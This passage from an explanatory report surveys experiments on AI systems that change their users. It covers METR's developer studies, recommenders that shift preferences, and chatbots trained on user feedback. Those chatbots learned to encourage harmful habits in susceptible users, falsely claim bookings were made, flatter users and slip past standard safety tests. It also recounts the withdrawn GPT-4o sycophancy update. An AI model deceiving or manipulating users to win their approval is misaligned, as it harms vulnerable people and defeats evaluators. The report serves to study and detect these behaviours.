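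A held-out group of the best size for retraining a score may be too small to check whether the score works. With 10,271 women held out, the expected difference in the rate of pre-eclampsia is only one to two standard errors, so the hospital could easily fail to detect a real benefit, or a harm of the same size.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues defend withholding the score by arguing that every patient ends up with an inaccurate score if nobody goes without one, whereas a holdout set confines the harm to a small group. They prove that, in a large enough population whose risks change over time, a holdout set leads to less total harm than keeping the old score or refitting it to treated patients. The argument is persuasive about total harm, but less so as a justification to a woman in the holdout set who develops pre-eclampsia, since the improved score will come too late for her. Haidar-Wehbe and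 colleagues accept that in some settings it is unacceptable to leave even one person without a score.

Doctors may also learn how the score behaves and apply what they learned to patients without scores. The researchers are not very worried about this, because a new score needs to predict patients' risk under current practice, including what doctors have learned. But it is a problem for anyone measuring the score's whole effect, as it was with the loan officers, because the score also affects the patients without scores. Assigning different doctors to the two groups would help, as long as doctors who change groups don't keep their old habits.

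### When people refuse to be in the control group

A hospital can decide which patients get a score, but many experiments depend on volunteers who agree to do without a tool they like. METR (2026), which evaluates the capabilities of AI systems, had increasing difficulty finding such volunteers among software developers. The tools in its experiments write code rather than forecast outcomes, but the difficulty would be the same for any system that people have come to rely on.

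METR ran its first experiment in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks.

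| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR regards the second set of results as unreliable. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment for the same reason. Some didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one completed none of them. Another said that working without AI was like "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to a taxi.

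Randomisation does not correct for tasks that never enter the experiment. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and that AI saves one hour on six of them and eight hours on the other four. Researchers will find a saving of 38% if the developer submits all ten tasks, but only 10% if the developer holds back the four where AI helps most.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds on the true speedup. This is likely, but it assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up, and METR's earlier work found that developers' estimates of the benefit can be quite unreliable. Other changes complicate the comparison between the studies. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people who would otherwise have accepted the no-AI condition. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard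 to say how long each task had taken.

METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers don't choose. It could also assign each developer to either always or never use AI. Developers could then no longer hold back selected tasks, but those most attached to AI would be even less likely to enrol.

Even if developers cooperated fully, one who gives up AI for a week would differ from one who has never used it. Developers who have spent a year delegating work to agents may have lost practice or organised their projects around the tools, which would make them slower without AI than they used to be. An experiment's estimate of the tool's benefit would include that loss.

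## Experiments with systems that gain by changing their users

A live experiment usually begins after a system has changed its users, and outsiders seldom know exactly what its owner trained it to do. Researchers who train a system themselves avoid both problems because they choose the objective and keep a copy of the system from before training. They can then check whether an owner who watched only accuracy, engagement or user ratings would have noticed any harm.

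### Training methods that exploit the shift

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learning algorithms that change the data they will later receive. A news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning what its readers like, or by steering its readership, driving away people who are hard to predict. Whether it learns to steer depends on whether its training method responds to how its choices affect later readers.

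In one of two small tests, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so predicting zero for both minimizes its expected error in the current round. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and reduces it by 1 in the next round, on average.

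In the other test, the learner chooses to "cooperate" or "defect", and its reward also depends on its previous choice.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by half a point and lowers the next round's by a full point. A learner trained only on its present reward should therefore always defect and earn −½ per round, although it would earn 0 by always cooperating. Cooperation is harmless in this test, but it represents any way of giving up present reward to make future users easier to predict.

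With ordinary training, learners almost always ignored the future, as the researchers intended. Adding population-based training changed this. It runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, and varies their training settings. If one learner has been cooperating and another defecting, the cooperator now earns about 0 per round and the defector −½, so the procedure replaces the defector with a copy of the cooperator. Neither learner looks ahead, but the selection favours learners that have improved their own surroundings. Head office made the same kind of selection in the earlier lending example when it compared its branches' losses and adopted the model with a 95% default rate.

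Large populations and frequent replacement made this more common. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, sometimes had the same result without a population. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last action, most of its cooperation followed cooperation and most of its defection followed defection. This made cooperating look more rewarding in a single round than it was.

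The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment every round, so if one learner gives up reward, another gets the resulting benefit. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour nearly to its level under ordinary training, but cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and replacement every round.

It didn't work in a more realistic simulation of a news service, in which seeing an article increased a reader's interest in the topic, and readers came back more often if the top article matched their interests. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. An owner who monitored only accuracy would have seen the improvement but not the change in interests. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, population-based training caused larger shifts once accuracy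 exceeded 60%, and smaller ones below that. After a few hundred rounds, typically only one type of reader was left.

Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shift into the news service, so the simulation can't show whether real readers behave this way. It does show that changing the training method can increase the shift even when the objective stays the same. The later experiments described here test related ideas in other systems and don't replicate this work.

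### Preferences with and without a recommender

Researchers need a baseline to judge whether a shift in users' preferences is acceptable. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed two. One is the user's initial preferences, which correspond to the pre-deployment record. The other is how the preferences would have developed if the recommender had shown items at random. They call this the "natural" shift and use it to approximate having no recommender.

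Let xₜ be the item that a user chooses at time t, uₜ the user's preferences at that time, and bₜ the preferences in the baseline world. If u·x is the value of item x to someone with preferences u, the distance from the baseline is

D = Σ E[uₜ·xₜ − bₜ·xₜ].

For example, if a user values a video at 3 but would have valued it at 1 without the recommender, that choice adds 2 to the distance. Carroll and colleagues trust the baselines more than an unfamiliar change, so they treat a large distance as a reason to investigate, though not as proof that the shift is bad.

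The researchers tested this on simulated users whose preferences gradually adapted to what they expected to see. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, so a recommender could raise engagement by shifting users towards those preferences. The researchers compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one that used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to maximise engagement over time. They also trained a version whose reward gave equal weight to current engagement and to the value of the chosen items under each baseline.

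| Recommender | Value by users' current preferences (engagement) | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with baselines in the reward | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

A company that compared only engagement would choose the long-term recommender, but users who had spent the same time with random items would have assigned its selections a negative value. Adding the baselines to the reward largely prevented this, but engagement fell by 30% compared with the ordinary long-term recommender. The paper calls this decrease slight, though a company that sells advertising might disagree. The improvement in the baseline columns is expected because the baselines were part of the reward. It shows that the method can control the shift, but not that users are better off.

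The researchers knew the simulated users' true preferences, but a platform would not know its users'. They therefore also estimated the table's values with a user model trained on 7,500 recorded histories, collected under a mixture of recommenders. The estimates ranked the ordinary and modified long-term recommenders correctly but were too high for the ordinary one. Under the random-item baseline, the estimated value of its selections was +2.05, while the true value was −1.09. A platform could therefore use such a model to compare recommenders and still badly underestimate the harm.

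Recommender research has continued to use learned models of users. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), a recommender trained against such a model earned the highest reward over ten rounds, as scored by that same model. The paper cautions that the model is a useful proxy for reward but not a perfect predictor of human behaviour.

The random-item baseline is also only a rough substitute for the no-model world, in which people would look for things themselves or ask friends. Direct measurements of how preferences change are starting to appear. *HorizonBench* (2026) includes a record of how 160 people's preferences changed around planned life events over 13 weeks. Such data could make simulated users more realistic.

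### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, moved from recommendations to conversation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model already trained to avoid harmful replies. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards its best-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from its worst-rated sixteenth. They used four settings:

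- Users told a chatbot therapist about problems such as drug use and gambling. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for advice on trying something harmful for the first time. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and far more of the simulated users went ahead.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool always failed. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk users out of the trip.
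- Users asked political questions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly even with extreme views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model.

In these runs, all users rewarded the harmful replies. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only some users did, and gave the chatbot background notes that described those users as gullible or dependent. Even when these susceptible users made up 2% of all users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It learned the harmful behaviour even faster when the only clue in the notes was a favourite colour, red for the susceptible users and blue for the rest.

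If the chatbot can't tell users apart, the share of susceptible users matters more. Let q be that share, g the approval that a harmful reply gains from each of them, and l the approval it loses from anyone else. The harmful reply raises average approval only if

q × g > (1 − q) × l.

If half of users are susceptible, g only has to exceed l, but if 2% are, g must be more than 49 times l, so targeting them requires a way to recognise them. In one experiment, half of the users were susceptible and both groups started with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

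Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. Scores for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often barely changed, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the differences from the original model disappeared. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful replies, even at 75% of the training data. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training generally helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped making false claims about bookings and instead discouraged users from travelling, which is harder to detect.

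Most of these experiments show a system exploiting its users' ratings rather than changing the users in a lasting way. The therapy and political conversations ended after one reply, so the users had no time to change. The chatbot's influence on what users did affected its later ratings only in the advice setting. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training was too unstable to show whether longer conversations make manipulation worse.

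### Later experiments with other models

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) adapted three of these settings and trained 11 models with a different method. Half of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, and a separate model judged the results. As in the original study, models treated susceptible users worse than others. Larger models did less harm in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm) but more in the advice and political settings (+0.81 and +0.72). The largest model had only 14 billion parameters, so it would be risky to extrapolate either trend to the largest commercial chatbots.

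Most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would become harmful, but sycophancy scores did in the advice setting, where the model had to infer from a message whether its writer wanted validation.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, asked what happens when a chatbot can't see which users want validation. They started from an existing method for training empathetic chatbots, in which 24.6% of the simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that differed only in this share, which ranged from 0% to 50%. They tested the resulting models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault.

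The original model told 34% of the at-fault writers that they were not in the wrong. After training without validation-seekers, the rate was 34% to 36%. Each ten-point increase in the percentage of validation-seekers raised the rate by three to four points. Writers who explicitly asked the chatbot to tell them if they were wrong got almost no protection. Averaged over the runs with 24.6% and 50% validation-seekers, their rate rose by 11 points, compared with 13 for writers who made no request.

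The chatbot also reassured more writers who were not at fault, and it distinguished them from those who were at fault as well as before. Testing only whether it could tell the two groups apart would therefore have missed the problem, as standard tests of sycophancy and empathy did. When the researchers instead told the chatbot during training what each user wanted, it mostly learned to reassure users who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. This reproduces the targeting that Williams and colleagues found, in a different setting and with a different model.

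The evidence from released chatbots is weaker. Zhang and colleagues compared six empathetic chatbots with the models their developers had built them from. Five were more likely than the original models to reassure writers who were at fault and had asked for honesty. But the chatbots differed from the original models in several ways, and a preregistered prediction about two of them held for only one.

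### Simulated users and built-in incentives

In all these experiments, the researchers or their simulation software determined what the users would reward. One could object that the results therefore show little about real people, as when a chatbot encourages gambling because simulated gamblers reward it. Williams and colleagues concede that some of their settings are unrealistic, since real booking tools don't always fail and harmful choices don't reliably lead to better ratings. They reply that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users sometimes reward harmful replies.

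This is a reasonable defence of the claim that such behaviour can arise, but it doesn't show how often it occurs in real services. Simulated users can also differ from people in unintended ways. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) found that a standard way of training simulators made them prolong conversations artificially and comply more rigidly than people do. A study by Wen and colleagues, cited by Williams and colleagues, provides some support with real people. It found that training on human ratings led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

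Zhang and colleagues' experiments partly support the objection about built-in incentives, because the main model did not become more reassuring when none of the users wanted validation. But the researchers took the 24.6% share from a training method others had already published, so someone can build in the incentive without meaning to. Eshuijs and colleagues also found that models could earn high ratings with safe replies, even though the reward gave them an incentive to produce harmful ones.

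*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that repeated updating can cause misalignment even without a harmful incentive. In one of its experiments, the simulated users gave only friendly feedback or harmless style preferences, and they accepted refusals. The user simulator never changed, so any drift would have to come from the chatbot.

### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

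In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and then withdrew it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Before release, the model generally did well in tests on prepared questions. The company also ran A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific release test for sycophancy and decided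 to trust the positive results from users.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and monitored early use, internal signals and user feedback over the next two days. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. By then the behaviour was also a big story outside the company, according to Willison (2025), who had heard from several journalists planning to write about it.

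OpenAI could return to the earlier model and compare the update with it, and it called the update "noticeably more sycophantic", but its account gives no figures for either model's sycophancy. The A/B tests measured how much people liked the models, and a randomised test that measures the wrong outcome can't reveal the harm, however many people take part. The earlier GPT-4o was also a poor baseline for a world without chatbots, because people had used versions of it for almost a year.

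OpenAI thinks that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse. It calls this an early assessment and describes no experiment that separates the causes. More generally, researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from training on feedback. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to a common measure, how often a model changes its answer when a user objects. This rate can rise because the model was less confident in its original answer, even if users' opinions influence it no more than before.

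The withdrawal also does not show that the update changed its users. The update was in full use for only a few days, and OpenAI reports no measurements of what people believed or did afterwards. The case does confirm a narrower point from the simulations, that ratings can favour a model its owner later judges harmful.

### Measuring lasting effects on people

Users may not notice sycophancy even when they can compare two chatbots. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with a more sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. Most did not notice the difference, and they rated both chatbots equally high for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. So even when users' ratings don't favour the more sycophantic chatbot, they may not help identify it.

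Detecting lasting effects requires measuring the people themselves. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers adjusted how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. Relationship-seeking versions increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.83 percentage points (95% interval 3.20 to 8.46) compared with relationship-avoiding versions. A single exposure had no detectable effect a month later. The experiments are direct evidence that a chatbot's design can change what people intend to do. Such chatbots may also create growing demand for themselves, but the evidence for this is correlational. Participants who felt more distress at parting from the chatbot also expressed stronger intentions to seek AI companionship.

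Both groups in that comparison talked to a chatbot. So did all the groups in the main comparison of a trial by OpenAI and MIT, described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The trial compared an engaging voice chatbot with a neutral voice chatbot and a text chatbot, and planned to measure loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Neither comparison can show effects that all versions of the chatbot share.

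Developers can also train on longer-term outcomes instead of immediate approval. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes A/B tests of such a system with real users. The researchers would have stopped the tests if distress or complaints had risen. They acknowledge that the same method could maximise engagement without such limits.

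### Shifts without an incentive

A system can change its users even if its training doesn't reward it for doing so. The short-sighted recommender of Carroll and colleagues took no account of users' future preferences, but still shifted them. Relative to the random-item baseline, the shift was 5.71 − 2.01 = 3.70, more than two fifths of the long-term recommender's 8.58. In the news simulation, readers' interests also changed under ordinary training, though more slowly.

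Removing the incentive, as context swapping tries to do, would leave such side effects in place. A comparison with a baseline can detect them, because the distance D doesn't depend on whether the system gained from the shift. But using D as a penalty would give the system an incentive to preserve people's preferences. Krueger and colleagues distinguish this from having no incentive to change them, which they often prefer because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. A recommender that loses reward whenever its users depart from the baseline would earn more by withholding a persuasive argument from them, even if they would later have been glad to read it.
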